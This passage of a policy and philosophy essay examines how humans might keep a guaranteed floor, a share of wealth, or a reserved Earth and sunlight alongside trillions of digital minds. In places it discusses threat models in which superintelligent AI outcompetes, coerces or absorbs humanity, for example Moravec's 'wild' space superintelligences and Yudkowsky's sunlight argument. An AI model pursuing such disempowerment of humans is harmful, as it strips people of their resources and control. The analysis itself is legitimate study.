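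A guaranteed floor therefore needs absolute priority, at least up to some limit on cost. A society could decide, for example, that lifting anyone to the threshold comes first as long as the total cost stays below 1% of its resources. This would answer part of Knight's objection by limiting how much others give up. It would also make the guarantee depend on growth, because 1% of the original $160 trillion economy would give each human only $200 a year.

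### Where the line lies and whether it moves

Crisp doubts that the threshold for having enough can be the satisfaction of needs. He imagines a society in which a poor group has all its basic and even non-basic needs met while many others are very wealthy, and he thinks compassion still favours some transfer to the poor group. This raises the question of whether the threshold rises with the wealth of others. Crisp also imagines an observer who knows of trillions of beings living far better than the best-off people on Earth. He finds it hard to know whether her threshold would be higher, but his intuition is that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being. He gives no further argument for this figure, and people who could easily have five hundred healthy years might reject it.

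Raising the threshold to the level of the super-beneficiaries would leave every human below it. In an example from Crisp, the threshold is a welfare level of 5, a contented dog is at 3 and a thousand humans in considerable pain are at 6. Because those below the threshold have absolute priority, giving the dog better biscuits, which would take it to 4, comes before relieving the humans' pain, which would take them to 20. Crisp says he is prepared to take this seriously. Under the higher threshold, humans would be in the dog's position, and a slightly better sofa for one contented person could come before an enormous gain for a trillion digital minds. A digital majority would have little reason to honour such a rule.

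Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, proposes two thresholds, one fixed and objective and the other moving with what relative fairness requires. The effect of a moving threshold depends heavily on what it tracks. Suppose it is 60% of what the typical individual has, like many official poverty lines, which are set at 60% of median income. The typical individual would be a digital mind. If it lives on $80 a year, 60% of its income is $48, which would not keep a human alive for two days at $10,000 a year. But if the threshold is 60% of the digital mind's well-being, each human needs 600 times the digital mind's income, and humans would take about 83% of all resources however rich the world became.

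A tiny share of total resources could be enough to guarantee humans a fixed level of well-being, because the cost of that level shrinks as a fraction of a growing total. So small a share cannot support a guarantee that rises with the well-being of digital minds. The guarantee would have to specify a kind of life rather than a sum of money, since demand from digital minds could push up the price of land and energy until a sum such as $10,000 no longer bought enough.

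The philosopher Jeff McMahan offers a middle position, which Crisp considers but does not adopt. McMahan measures an individual's fortune against the lives open to a being with its psychological capacities and the lives of others in certain comparison classes. The threshold for humans could then rise with medicine and longer lifespans without rising with the well-being of digital minds. But each super-beneficiary would have its own threshold, far above the human one. A mind that lived ten times better than any human might count as badly off, and bringing it up to its threshold could take more resources than the whole human guarantee.

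### Whether digital minds have the same claim

Crisp states his principle for "any being", so it covers digital minds that can fare well or badly. Shulman and Bostrom's principle of substrate non-discrimination strengthens the case by giving equal moral status to any two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of. Under that principle, an emulated teacher living in misery would have as strong a claim to enough as a biological teacher in the same state.

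Shulman and Bostrom consider several ways to defend a privilege for humans. States already give more welfare to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners, so a species might also favour its members. But people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other groups and abusing animals, and they ask whether favouring humans would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. Favouring those who are socially close wouldn't reliably favour humans either, because a digital assistant may be closer to someone than a distant human stranger. A bargaining theory could give humans a large share while they are powerful, but it would stop protecting them once they lost that power and most needed protection.

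A universal floor is more affordable than it sounds because it guarantees a standard of living, not an equal sum of money. Supporting a trillion digital minds would cost $10 trillion a year, or $10 each, while supporting eight billion humans would cost $80 trillion, or $10,000 each. Humans would receive eight-ninths of the money. Societies already spend more on those whose lives are costly to support, and Shulman and Bostrom give the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family as examples. This precedent is one reply to a digital mind that calls the split unfair.

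The analogy with disability would weaken if people could move cheaply into digital form. A digital critic could then say that biological life is an expensive taste that others shouldn't have to pay for, since an equally good digital life would cost a thousandth as much. This criticism assumes that a person survives the move. Many people would reasonably doubt that, and they would stay biological in order to stay alive.

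A universal floor would also change how owners treat digital workers. A wage that just covers hardware and electricity keeps a mind running but doesn't guarantee it a good life. Employers whose digital workers lacked a good life would have to pay them more or have fewer of them.

### When not everyone can have enough

The $160 trillion fund could bring all eight billion humans and eight trillion digital minds up to the line. With more digital minds than that, some individuals must stay below it. Timmer distinguishes giving priority to benefits for people below the line from giving priority to benefits that lift people over it, and these priorities now conflict. Getting as many as possible over the line means starting with digital minds, because $10,000 lifts either one human or a thousand digital minds. Twelve trillion digital minds would take $120 trillion, leaving enough for four billion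 humans. Sixteen trillion would leave nothing for humans. A population of one trillion digital minds that doubled every month would reach 16 trillion in four months.

Crisp's rule also counts how many minds are below the line, so it would help humans only if they were much worse off than the digital minds competing with them. Starving people might be, but their advantage would shrink as the number of digital claimants grew. Giving everybody the same fraction of enough would be gentler on humans. With 16 trillion digital minds, that fraction would be two-thirds, or $6,667 for a human and $6.67 for a digital mind. With 160 trillion, a human would get about $950. Any version of a universal floor can protect humans only if limits on copying, or some other measure, keep the number of needy minds within what the economy can support.

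### What the floor costs in digital lives

Supporting one human for eighty years at $10,000 a year costs as much as supporting a thousand digital lives of the same length. Whether anyone can defend spending the money on the human depends on whose lives are being compared.

If nobody has created the thousand minds, a sufficientarian can answer, much as someone with a person-affecting view would, that minds that do not exist cannot fall below the line. If the minds exist and already have enough, absolute priority favours the human, because she has less than enough, while more money would give them extra years on top of a sufficient life.

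The hard case is a thousand existing minds that will die young without the money. Shulman and Bostrom argue that minds which could live for a long time, but whose owners soon replace them with newer ones, could have an especially strong claim to resources. On Crisp's figure of eighty years, a mind that its owner deletes after a week has had nowhere near enough. Each of the thousand minds has the same kind of claim as the human, so a universal sufficientarian cannot favour her on grounds of need.

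She might still have a better claim on other grounds. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do. Shulman and Bostrom note that if the money is already hers, these theories often treat giving it away as admirable but optional and forbid others to take it. One could also hold the owner responsible, since he created the minds knowing that he would not support them. He would then be the one who ought to pay, but that doesn't help the minds if he refuses.

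### Protecting humans as a group

A floor for every human would not ensure that humans continue to exist. If people gradually stopped having children and the last generation died content, nobody would have fallen below the floor. On other theories, this outcome may be an improvement. Suppose that the resources for one happy human life could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times that human's well-being. When the choice is about whom to create, a total utilitarian counts the replacement as a thousandfold improvement. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of each individual's well-being counts it as a hundredfold improvement.

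Group prioritarianism is a recent theory designed to resist this result. It adds up the well-being within each group, applies a flattening curve to each total, and sums the results. Once digital minds as a group are extremely well off, further gains to them count for less than gains to humanity. With two groups and a square root as the curve, the best division of resources gives humans one part for every k parts that go to digital minds, where k is how many times more efficiently digital minds turn resources into well-being. If k is 1,000, humans get about 0.1%. If k is 10,000, they get about 0.01%, the same share as under the compromise policy.

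The match with the compromise policy is less impressive because it depends on the choice of curve. With a logarithm, humans get half of everything at any value of k. With the square root, their share shrinks as digital minds improve, and at a k of one million it is 0.0001%. The theory also needs a principled definition of a group. If digital minds form ten equally efficient groups instead of one, the human share under the square root falls to roughly a tenth of what it was. And because only the group's total matters, a decent life for every human counts the same as a splendid life for a few if the totals are equal. The theory gives a reason to keep humanity going, so it could supplement a floor for individuals, but it cannot replace one.

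### The version that supports a human floor

The most defensible version of the guarantee applies sufficientarianism's positive thesis to every existing mind, human or digital. It sets a fixed level of well-being and puts raising anyone to that level before any gain above it, at least within a generous limit on what others must give up. Above that level it needs the shift thesis, because the negative thesis would allow a society to take everything humans have beyond the minimum.

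This version guarantees humans enough only if few enough digital minds fall below the line. That would be the case if most digital minds could pay for good lives out of their own work, or if the law required their creators to support them. If too many do fall below the line, humans have the same claim as trillions of others who can be helped with far fewer resources. Humans would then need a claim that those minds lack, such as title to property that humans owned before most of the minds existed.

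## How the human share shrinks or grows when it is held as wealth

Humans own nearly all property today, so the simplest way for them to keep a share is to hold on to it. Digital minds would run the economy, and humans would become rentiers, living on dividends, rent and interest instead of work.

Hanson gives the best-known version in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, about a society of emulated minds, or ems. In its *Introduction*, humans live far from the em cities, most of them comfortably retired on their investments in the em economy. That economy doubles about every month, and the whole era may last only a year or two. Most ems can barely afford to exist while working half or more of their waking hours, although Hanson thinks most of them would still find it good to be an em. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* reports his advice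 to prepare for this era by holding assets likely to keep their value, such as stocks, real estate and intellectual property.

When an economy doubles every month, investing late reduces a person's share of wealth far more than moderate spending does. Someone who invests from the start and spends 3% of her wealth a year loses about 3% of her share that year. If she instead keeps her savings in cash for the first ten months, she loses 99.9% of her share, because the economy has doubled ten times while her savings have not grown.

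Hanson's humans also do well partly because ems earn so little. If digital minds were paid enough to live well and save, their savings would add to total wealth, and the human share would fall faster.

### The arithmetic of a shrinking share

Suppose that human wealth earns a return r each year, after tax and wear, and that humans spend a fraction c of it. Human wealth then grows at the rate r − c. If total wealth grows at g, the human share s after t years is:

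s(t) = s(0) · exp((r − c − g)t)

If r and g are both 30% and humans spend 3% of their wealth each year, the exponent after 100 years is −3, so the human share falls to about 5% of its starting value. A share that started at 10% of all wealth would fall to 0.5%. Over the same century, human wealth and annual spending would both grow by a factor of e²⁷, or about 5 × 10¹¹.

Small differences in the rates have large effects over a century:

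| Case | r | c | g | Human share after 100 years, relative to its start | Growth of human wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 30% | 3% | 30% | 5% | 5 × 10¹¹ times |
| Humans spend a tenth as much | 30% | 0.3% | 30% | 74% | 8 × 10¹² times |
| Digital minds also spend 3% | 30% | 3% | 27% | 100% | 5 × 10¹¹ times |
| Human investments do slightly worse | 28% | 3% | 30% | 0.7% | 7 × 10¹⁰ times |
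| Humans hold old bonds that pay 5% | 5% | 3% | 30% | under a trillionth | 7 times |

If everyone earns the same return r and nobody saves out of wages, total wealth grows at r minus the average fraction of wealth that owners spend. So the base case is a world where digital minds own nearly everything and reinvest nearly all of it. The human share shrinks there only because humans spend a larger fraction of their wealth than the other owners do. If they spent a smaller fraction than average, their share would grow.

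Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion about rich and poor humans in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They argue that once almost all income comes from investments, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who started richest, save the most and take the right amount of risk. Digital minds could be built to save almost all their income.

But humans need not spend a constant fraction of their wealth. If they begin by spending 3% of it a year, and their spending grows by 10% a year while their wealth earns 30%, all their future spending uses up only 15% of their initial share, and they keep the other 85% indefinitely. In the hundredth year they would spend 22,000 times as much as at the start. People whose wants level off would find a large share easiest to keep, though they have the least use for it.

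The base case also can't last much longer than a century, because energy use growing with the economy at 30% a year from its present level would reach the Sun's whole output after about 102 years. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) describes a standard model in which investors stop adding capital once the return, after wear and obsolescence, falls to the 3–5% they require to put off spending. Total wealth would then stop growing, and humans who spent no more than they earned would keep the share they still had.

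### When the share matters more than the level

In the base case, human wealth grows enormously, but the human share falls sharply because total wealth grows twenty times more. For anything the economy can make more of, such as food, medicine or computing power, only the level of human wealth matters. The share matters for things that people can only get by outbidding or outvoting someone else.

Land is a clear example because Earth has only about 149 million square kilometres of it. If all owners devoted the same fraction of their wealth to land, humans with 0.01% of all wealth would own 0.01% of the land, or about 1.9 square metres for each of eight billion people. If humans valued land more and devoted ten times as large a fraction of their wealth to it, each would get about 19 square metres. Making everyone a billion times richer would raise the price of land but leave these areas unchanged.

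Voting power in a company depends on the share owned, so owners who go from 60% of a firm's shares to 3% lose the power to choose its directors, even if their 3% is worth far more than the 60% was. The outcomes of lobbying and lawsuits also depend on how much the other side can spend. A falling human share of wealth could therefore eventually threaten the amount humans own, if they became too weak to stop changes in the law that took away their wealth.

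Not everyone thinks a falling share is bad in itself. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that if AI agents deserve control over the future as much as human children do, gradual and peaceful human disempowerment is much less troubling. This is a serious reply to people who regret the loss of human influence for its own sake, but it doesn't address the worry that humans will lose the influence they need to protect their standard of living.

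### Whether owners keep up with the economy

Most participants in the debate since 2024 agree that capital as a whole would become more valuable as human labour lost its value. In an older essay, *Machine intelligence and capital*, Christiano argues that with human-level machine intelligence, value would lie in machines, land, natural resources and ideas, which their producers can own in a way that nobody can own a worker. Trammell and Patel add that the number of workers has so far limited the returns to accumulating capital, since a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Robots that need no human operator would remove that limit, and capital's share of income could approach 100%.

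Albrecht replies that the capital share can rise without reaching 100%. To reach 100%, either machines must replace workers perfectly in every task, or returns must stay forever above what savers demand, however much capital exists. He also points out that fast progress makes last year's equipment obsolete. This dispute matters less than it seems for people who live off their investments. If Albrecht is right, they keep some wages as well as their dividends, although anyone who put her savings into one generation of chips might lose that money.

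Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that by default today's owners of capital would not own tomorrow's, even if humans began by owning everything and the rule of law held throughout. He compares them with the landed aristocracy, which owned most capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution but became a minor or irrelevant force within 100 to 200 years, often without violence. Factories and railways earned more than farmland and could expand much further, so industrialists who started with far less overtook the landowners. Beren expects AI to bring new kinds of capital with the same advantages, perhaps including ownership of minds.

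An aristocrat could have sold land and bought railway shares, and a modern investor can buy an index fund that holds shares in every listed company. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* recommends index funds, and adds that equally good AI advisers would give everyone about the same return, which would freeze the distribution of wealth. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay, however, expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, because new forms of capital would appear too quickly for anyone to index them well and AIs would know more about them than humans do.

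The growth of private firms gives some support to the worry that humans may be unable to buy the fastest-growing assets. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Outsiders find it hard to value a firm whose main asset is secret technology, so such firms often raise money from a few large investors. If small investors held very little of the world's wealth, firms would also have little reason to go public. But listed companies can own stakes in private ones, and AI might make it cheaper to pool small savings. If humans could buy only assets that grew at 25% while total wealth grew at 30%, their share would fall to 0.7% of its starting level in a century even if they spent nothing.

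### Other lawful ways to lose ground

Companies can dilute their owners by issuing new shares. If a firm issues 2% more shares every year, an owner who never buys more will see her percentage of the firm fall to about 14% of what it was after a century. Her shares need not lose value if the firm sells the new ones at a fair price, but she has a smaller share of the votes and of later profits. She also loses money if the firm issues the shares cheaply to insiders.

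A cleverer counterparty can also take a little from each deal. If humans trade their whole portfolio ten times a year and lose 0.1% each time, they lose 1% a year, which cuts their share by a further 63% in a century. A counterparty that also thinks faster can take more. Hanson's typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human, so a human who takes two days to consider an offer gives the em more than five years to prepare the next one. Humans could avoid much of the loss by trading rarely or by using their own AI advisers, provided the advisers worked in their interest.

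Humans might also pay more and more to use AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI belongs to foreigners, who collect a rent (payment above the competitive level) of about an eighth of the country's output. If they reinvest all of it in the country, they end up owning around 70% of its capital. If they send it all abroad, they acquire none of the capital, but the country's output falls to 70–75% of what it would have been. If the rent rises to a quarter of output or more, foreigners' share of the capital approaches 100%. These are numerical results from one set of assumptions, and the model has no digital minds that own property. But Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that for people inside a country it makes no difference whether the gains go to foreigners or to an autonomous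 AI.

Rising prices hurt humans who need to buy. Astral Codex Ten predicts that anything in fixed supply, such as land on Earth and authentic old artefacts, will rise enormously in value as the population expands through space. People who already own land would gain, while tenants would have to bid against digital minds. Owning a house may be poor protection against rising land prices, since much of a house's price usually comes from the building and from being near other people. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a median US house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

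An owner whose land has become valuable may still lose it to taxes. Suppose a family's flat could hold forty racks of computers, and digital minds would pay $25,000 a year to house each rack. A tax equal to the full rental value of the space would cost the family $1 million a year. The same tax would apply to everyone, but only the digital bidders could afford it. A tax on matter would also burden humans more, because a human needs far more matter to live than a digital mind does.

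Even a tax meant to make people more equal could shrink the human share. Trammell and Patel want a high, progressive tax on capital, and according to Astral Codex Ten, governments may well tax wealth until it is distributed equally. If a trillion digital minds also qualified for equal shares, humans would hold 0.8% of all wealth, and further copying would reduce that, just as it reduces equal payments.

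In the share equation, someone who starts with no wealth stays at zero, whatever the return. About 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no stocks in 2022. The wealthiest 1% of American households hold 54% of publicly traded stock owned by households, while the bottom half hold 1%. Poor countries would have a similar problem. Trammell and Patel expect them to stop catching up once their labour no longer attracts investment, so their relative incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they began with. Humans as a group could therefore hold 10% of all wealth while billions of them had no income.

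### A grant, an income, a percentage or a holding nobody can sell

A society that wanted every human to share in the gains could hand out property once, pay a regular income, promise a fixed percentage of output, or give each person a holding she cannot sell. To compare them, suppose each form starts by paying every human $200 a year, a total of 1.6% of today's world output of about $100 trillion. Output and total wealth then grow at 30% a year, compounded continuously, for 30 years, reaching about 8,100 times their starting size. The one-time grant of property is $6,667 per person, and its owner spends 3% of it a year.

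| Form | Payment per person in year 30 | Human part of output in year 30 | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed income of $200 | $200 | 0.0002% | growth and rising prices make it worthless |
| One-time grant, kept invested | $660,000 | 0.65% | the owner sells it, is cheated or invests badly |
| Unsellable holding that pays out 3% | $660,000 | 0.65% | other owners reinvest more, or its managers fail |
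| Fixed 1.6% of output | $1.6 million | 1.6% | the payers stop paying or redefine output |

Growiec and colleagues compare such policies in their September 2026 survey. They assume a technology that can do every economically valuable task better than humans, and they expect physical capital, such as computers and robots, to become the bottleneck for growth and receive nearly all income. The policies they expect to work are therefore those that spread the income from this capital.

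They find that a universal basic income fixed in money soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy. It has to rise with output or total capital, and its effect depends on who pays for it. They call an equal payment by itself neutral for inequality, but while it leaves the gaps between incomes unchanged, it reduces the ratios. If two people earn $20,000 and $200,000, giving each $20,000 more leaves the gap at $180,000 but cuts the ratio from 10 to 5.5.

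Paying for the income with a tax on capital reduces inequality but leaves the capital with the same few owners, who have a reason to hide it, move it abroad or lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. Moving it would be easy, as Trammell and Patel show with an investor who puts all new investment into the cheaper of two countries. She would have twice as much capital there after about a decade at a 5% return, but after one year at a 100% return. A promise of a fixed percentage of output therefore depends on cooperation between nearly all the places where capital could go, including international waters and space.

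The survey also covers a plan for the state to sell permits to build robots and computers and pay out the revenue as a dividend. This works much like a capital tax but is harder to evade, because builders pay before the machines exist. A tax on the use of AI models does worst, because abundant software ends up earning almost none of the economy's income. A consumption tax could work well during the transition, but may fail if AI uses much of what the economy makes for purposes other than human consumption. Taxing the energy and hardware that digital minds need to stay alive would raise revenue but fall hardest on the poorest of them.

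Growiec and colleagues see the most promise in universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the income from capital. Unlike the taxes, it changes who owns the capital, and it rises with the capital stock without any special rule. They describe a proposal to require large firms to transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. They add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their holdings of universal basic capital, or the policy would stop reducing inequality. A one-time grant lacks this protection. Astral Codex Ten imagines two people who receive $50,000 each when investments grow a thousandfold in a year. The one who invests half of it has $25 million at the start of the second year, and the other has only her next payment.

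A ban on sales prevents hasty decisions but not dilution. A fund that pays out 3% a year while other owners reinvest everything loses share under the share equation, just as a private investor would. The survey's claim that basic capital keeps pace by itself therefore holds only if the fund reinvests as much as other owners do or receives part of all new capital. Trammell and Patel suggest limiting how much people may spend each year, so that nobody permanently runs down the assets that they and their heirs will live on. In the base case, though, the limit would have to be zero to keep the human share constant.

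A regular top-up would be cheaper for humans. Others would have to replace what humans spend to hold the human share steady. This costs c × s of total wealth each year, where c is the fraction of their wealth that humans spend and s is their share of the total. If humans hold 1.6% of total wealth and spend 3% of their holdings a year, the top-up is about 0.05% of total wealth a year, in an economy growing by 30%. For the compromise share of 0.01%, it is 0.0003%. Digital minds would hardly notice the cost, but humans would depend on them to keep paying it.

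The survey ranks its policies mainly by how they affect inequality among humans, and it assumes that no AI takeover occurs. It also describes a dual economy in which AI respects human property but keeps its own earnings and builds its own machines. In that economy, the human share of capital shrinks towards zero because the human part barely grows while the AI part grows quickly. In Hanson's scenario, humans avoid this by investing in the em economy. So besides keeping their existing assets, humans need a lasting right to invest in new firms, or a holding that automatically includes a share of those firms.

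## Land and sunlight reserved for biological humans

People can buy land only while they can match other bids. On the earlier figures, eight billion people who together held 0.01% of all wealth could afford about 1.9 square metres each. A reserved territory keeps some land off the open market, with rules that set who may live there and who may own it, whatever outsiders offer.

### Earth for humans, zones and enclaves

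The fullest plan is in the roboticist Hans Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993), an essay that grew into a chapter of his 1998 book *Robot*. It keeps Earth for biological humans and sends whatever outgrows them into space. People live in small self-governing communities and vote themselves a pension from birth, funded by taxes on fully automated companies. These companies can own property and make contracts but cannot vote, and designers build corporate law into their motives so that they have no wish to cheat. High taxes on large or dangerous plants push heavy industry and research to the asteroids. The Moon may be off limits to any firm that would change how it looks.

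On Moravec's Earth, people may improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". Anyone who wants to go further, for example by moving into a machine body, must give up legal standing as a human, and with it police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they get enough money for a comfortable homestead in space and complete freedom there. Moravec calls such people Exes, a name he also gives to company divisions in space whose parent firms have failed. He also considers letting one copy of a person leave while another, altered to prefer staying, remains on Earth.

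Under these harsh terms, a dying woman whose only hope was brain emulation would have to leave her family for good, and the machines that stay to serve humans would have no political rights. Moravec expects few qualms about keeping even very superior thinking machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because designers can build robots to enjoy the role. If those machines were conscious, Earth would be where digital minds had the fewest rights, even though the arrangement is meant to be good for them too. A reserve could avoid this by using only machines that cannot be benefited or harmed, if people could identify them. It could also pay the digital minds who worked there and let them leave.

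The physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* sketches twelve possible futures, including a libertarian utopia that divides Earth into zones. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn 2017) summarizes it as a future in which humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist peacefully thanks to property rights. Machine zones contain factories and computers but no biological life. In mixed zones, people live alongside robots and hybrids. Human-only zones ban technologically enhanced people and machines as intelligent as humans. Nobody has to leave Earth, so the dying woman could move to a mixed zone and her family could visit.

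Property rights alone would not keep a human-only zone human. Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs should have the right to own and trade property, and that this would make them less likely to rebel. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan asks what AIs could own, and Assadi mentions stocks, bonds and land. Under those rules a digital mind could buy land in any zone whose owners were willing to sell. The family whose flat could hold forty racks of computers, at $25,000 a year per rack, would lose $970,000 a year by letting it to human tenants for $30,000. Every landowner in the zone would have a similar reason to ask for an exception, so a lasting zone needs a ban on selling or letting to digital minds, and probably some payment to the owners who lose by it.

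Hanson's humans live far from the em cities and might not need a ban at first. Emulated workers gain from being packed together and would pay little for a distant farm, so prices could keep the two populations apart. But this would work only while the cities stay compact. If they covered a ten-thousandth of Earth's land and their area doubled every month along with the economy, they would cover all of it in a little over thirteen months.

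### What it costs to leave Earth alone

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would by default kill everyone, calculates that Earth receives 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The 0.01% in the compromise policy is about 220,000 times as large. Yudkowsky doesn't find this reassuring. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks. Whether digital minds would want to spare the light depends on their motives, and the small fraction shows only that they would lose little by doing so.

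Reserving Earth's sunlight for biological humans looks like a larger sacrifice when measured in lives. At 20 watts each, the sunlight that reaches Earth could run about 9 × 10¹⁵ digital minds, or a little over a million for every human now alive. The compromise policy gives up about 240 billion digital minds for each human, so a total utilitarian who can accept the policy has no reason to object to reserving Earth's sunlight.

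Yudkowsky puts the power needed to keep eight billion human bodies alive at 800 gigawatts, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight falling on Earth. If only human survival mattered, everybody could live underground and eat food grown under lamps. That would take much more than 800 gigawatts, but still a tiny part of the sunlight. So the case for a sunlit Earth has to rest on what people value about it, including its seas, forests and other animals.

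Measured by matter, Earth is a much bigger concession.

| What is being shared | Earth's fraction | Compared with a 0.01% share |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's light | 0.000000045% | 220,000 times smaller |
| All matter in the solar system | 0.0003% | 33 times smaller |
| All matter outside the Sun | 0.22% | 22 times larger |
| Rock in the inner planets and the Moon | 50% | 5,000 times larger |

Digital minds that could mine the Sun or the giant planets would lose little by leaving Earth alone. If they could use only rock near the Sun, sparing Earth would mean giving up half of that rock. Until they could mine more, an agreement that promised humans both the whole planet and 0.01% of everything would contradict itself, unless it specified that the parties were dividing sunlight.

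Sunlight would also need a clear path to Earth. Because the Sun is a wide disc, collectors orbiting at Mercury's distance would have to leave a window about 860,000 kilometres across for all of it to be visible from Earth. That window is 0.0014% of a full shell at that distance, about 30,000 times the fraction of sunlight that reaches Earth but only a seventh of the share the compromise policy gives humans. Collectors further out could catch the light that missed Earth. But the window would have to follow Earth around the Sun. If the inner collectors could not keep it aligned, and had to fold away whenever they crossed the plane of Earth's orbit, the builders would lose about 0.7% of the light at that distance, seventy times the human share.

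Heat is a worse problem. Collectors eventually turn nearly all the light they catch into heat, which they must radiate away as infrared. A full shell of collectors around the Sun, inside Earth's orbit, would give off about as much power as the Sun does now. Without a window to let sunlight through, Earth would stay warm but go dark, and plants cannot live on infrared. With a window, Earth would get its normal sunlight and at least as much energy again from the shell. On the simplest estimate, its average temperature would rise from 15 °C to over 80 °C. The builders could prevent this by pointing their radiators away from Earth. If they did but their collectors still blocked a tenth of the sunlight, Earth would cool by about 7 °C, and spreading ice would cool it further.

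Reserving only the planet for humans would therefore protect very little. They would need something like an easement, a right that limits what other owners may do with their own property, and it would have to cover engineering a hundred million kilometres away.

The reservation would also have to cover the Sun. The Sun holds more than 99.8% of the solar system's matter, and digital minds that wanted as much computing as possible might prefer to take it apart for building material, or to dim it to save its fuel. Lifting the Sun's matter against its own gravity would take roughly as much energy as the Sun gives off in 20 million years. To do it faster, they would need more power than sunlight provides, perhaps from fusing the hydrogen as they collected it. They could offer to replace Earth's sunlight with artificial light, which would take 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts for as long as anyone lived there.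 Earth's inhabitants might reasonably refuse, because somebody else could then switch off their light.

### Before industry can move to space

These fractions are small only if digital minds can already use the rest of the solar system. At first they will be on Earth, where the power stations and chip factories are, so a promise to keep the whole planet for humans would leave them with nowhere to live.

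A zone reserved for digital minds might meet their energy needs for a time. One per cent of Earth's land is about 1.5 million square kilometres, a little less than Mongolia. Covered with solar panels that deliver 40 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, it would yield about 6 × 10¹³ watts, three times what humanity uses now. That would run three trillion minds at 20 watts each, although nobody knows how to build one that efficient. If digital minds began with a tenth of humanity's present energy use and their demand grew by 30% a year, they would use all of the zone's power in about thirteen years and have reason to ask for another zone.

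Nuclear power would need less land but would add heat. If power plants on Earth released a hundred times as much heat as humanity does today, the planet would warm by about 1.2 °C from that heat alone. At 30% growth a year, an economy would reach that level in about eighteen years, so the early agreement would have to divide a heat budget as well as land. Under a cap of a hundred times today's use, each human could use 250 kilowatts if humans took the whole budget. Every trillion digital minds running at 20 watts each would use 1% of it.

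A human reserve would burden digital minds most in this early period, when humans would also have the most power to insist on one because they would still own most of the planet. Bostrom and Shulman think the contest would then move to space, where most future resources lie, and they conclude that existing territorial and property arrangements "do not offer a stable framework". A society with access to space could quickly dwarf one without it, and once it had overwhelming military dominance, it could easily coerce the other. They want states to supplement the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars states from claiming territory in space but does little to settle who may use the resources there. If humans secured Earth but left space unregulated, they would be giving up the means to defend Earth.

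Moravec's own plan has this weakness, as he knew. In space his Exes live under no law. They compete, merge and redesign themselves, and others are likely to take the matter and energy of any that falls behind. The space economy also grows faster than Earth's "tame" one. Earth's defence depends on "police" clauses that Moravec would write into the core law of the tame companies, so that they join forces against outlaws and, if necessary, defend the planet.

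In 1995 Moravec warned *Wired* about a company that fails and leaves its research division unsupervised in space, where it turns into "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", according to a collection of old predictions at Elon University. A passage from his book *Robot*, which Fehlinger (2001) copied into an online discussion in *Re*, says the genteel life on Earth "cannot last forever" because something among the Exes will sooner or later come back and do harm. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he says that tame superintelligences could protect and support humans "for a while", and that the future belongs to the wild ones.

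He did not find this tragic, because he thought of machines as humanity's children. *We, robots?*, Dewdney's (1999) review of the book, interprets all its regulations as ways to get superintelligences off Earth so that they can evolve freely. Moravec goes further in an excerpt printed in Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, where an expanding bubble of computation absorbs the old world and recreates everything of interest inside itself. The beings it absorbs may live on as simulations without noticing. Anyone who wanted a reserve in order to remain biological would consider this the end of the reserve. Moravec therefore gives detailed rules for a human Earth, but also good reasons to doubt that it would last beside an ungoverned frontier.

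### Reserves that the stronger side took back

The Cherokee held their land in the south-eastern United States under treaties with the federal government, including the 1791 Treaty of Holston, which guaranteed them all the land they had not given up. They took up settled farming, and by 1828 they had a written constitution and a newspaper. Prospectors then found gold there, and Georgia extended its laws over Cherokee land. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830.

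The Cherokee went to court with a former US attorney general as their lawyer. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it. In December 1835 a small faction signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up the land for $5 million. Nearly 16,000 Cherokee signed a protest, but the Senate ratified the treaty the next year by a single vote. In 1838 the army began rounding up the Cherokee, and about 16,000 people were forced to move to what is now Oklahoma. A common estimate is that 4,000 of them died.

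Assadi argues that removing the Cherokee was not even in the interest of the stronger side. Thomas Jefferson's policy had encouraged Native Americans to farm more intensively, so that they would need less land and could sell the rest without harm. Assadi thinks this had worked well with the Cherokee, and blames the removal on racist ideology and on the government's inability to keep settlers out. The removal made other tribes distrust American promises, which worsened the expensive wars that followed. He may be right about the country as a whole, but Georgia's settlers got the land while other people paid for the wars. A promise can therefore fail even when breaking it benefits only part of the stronger side.

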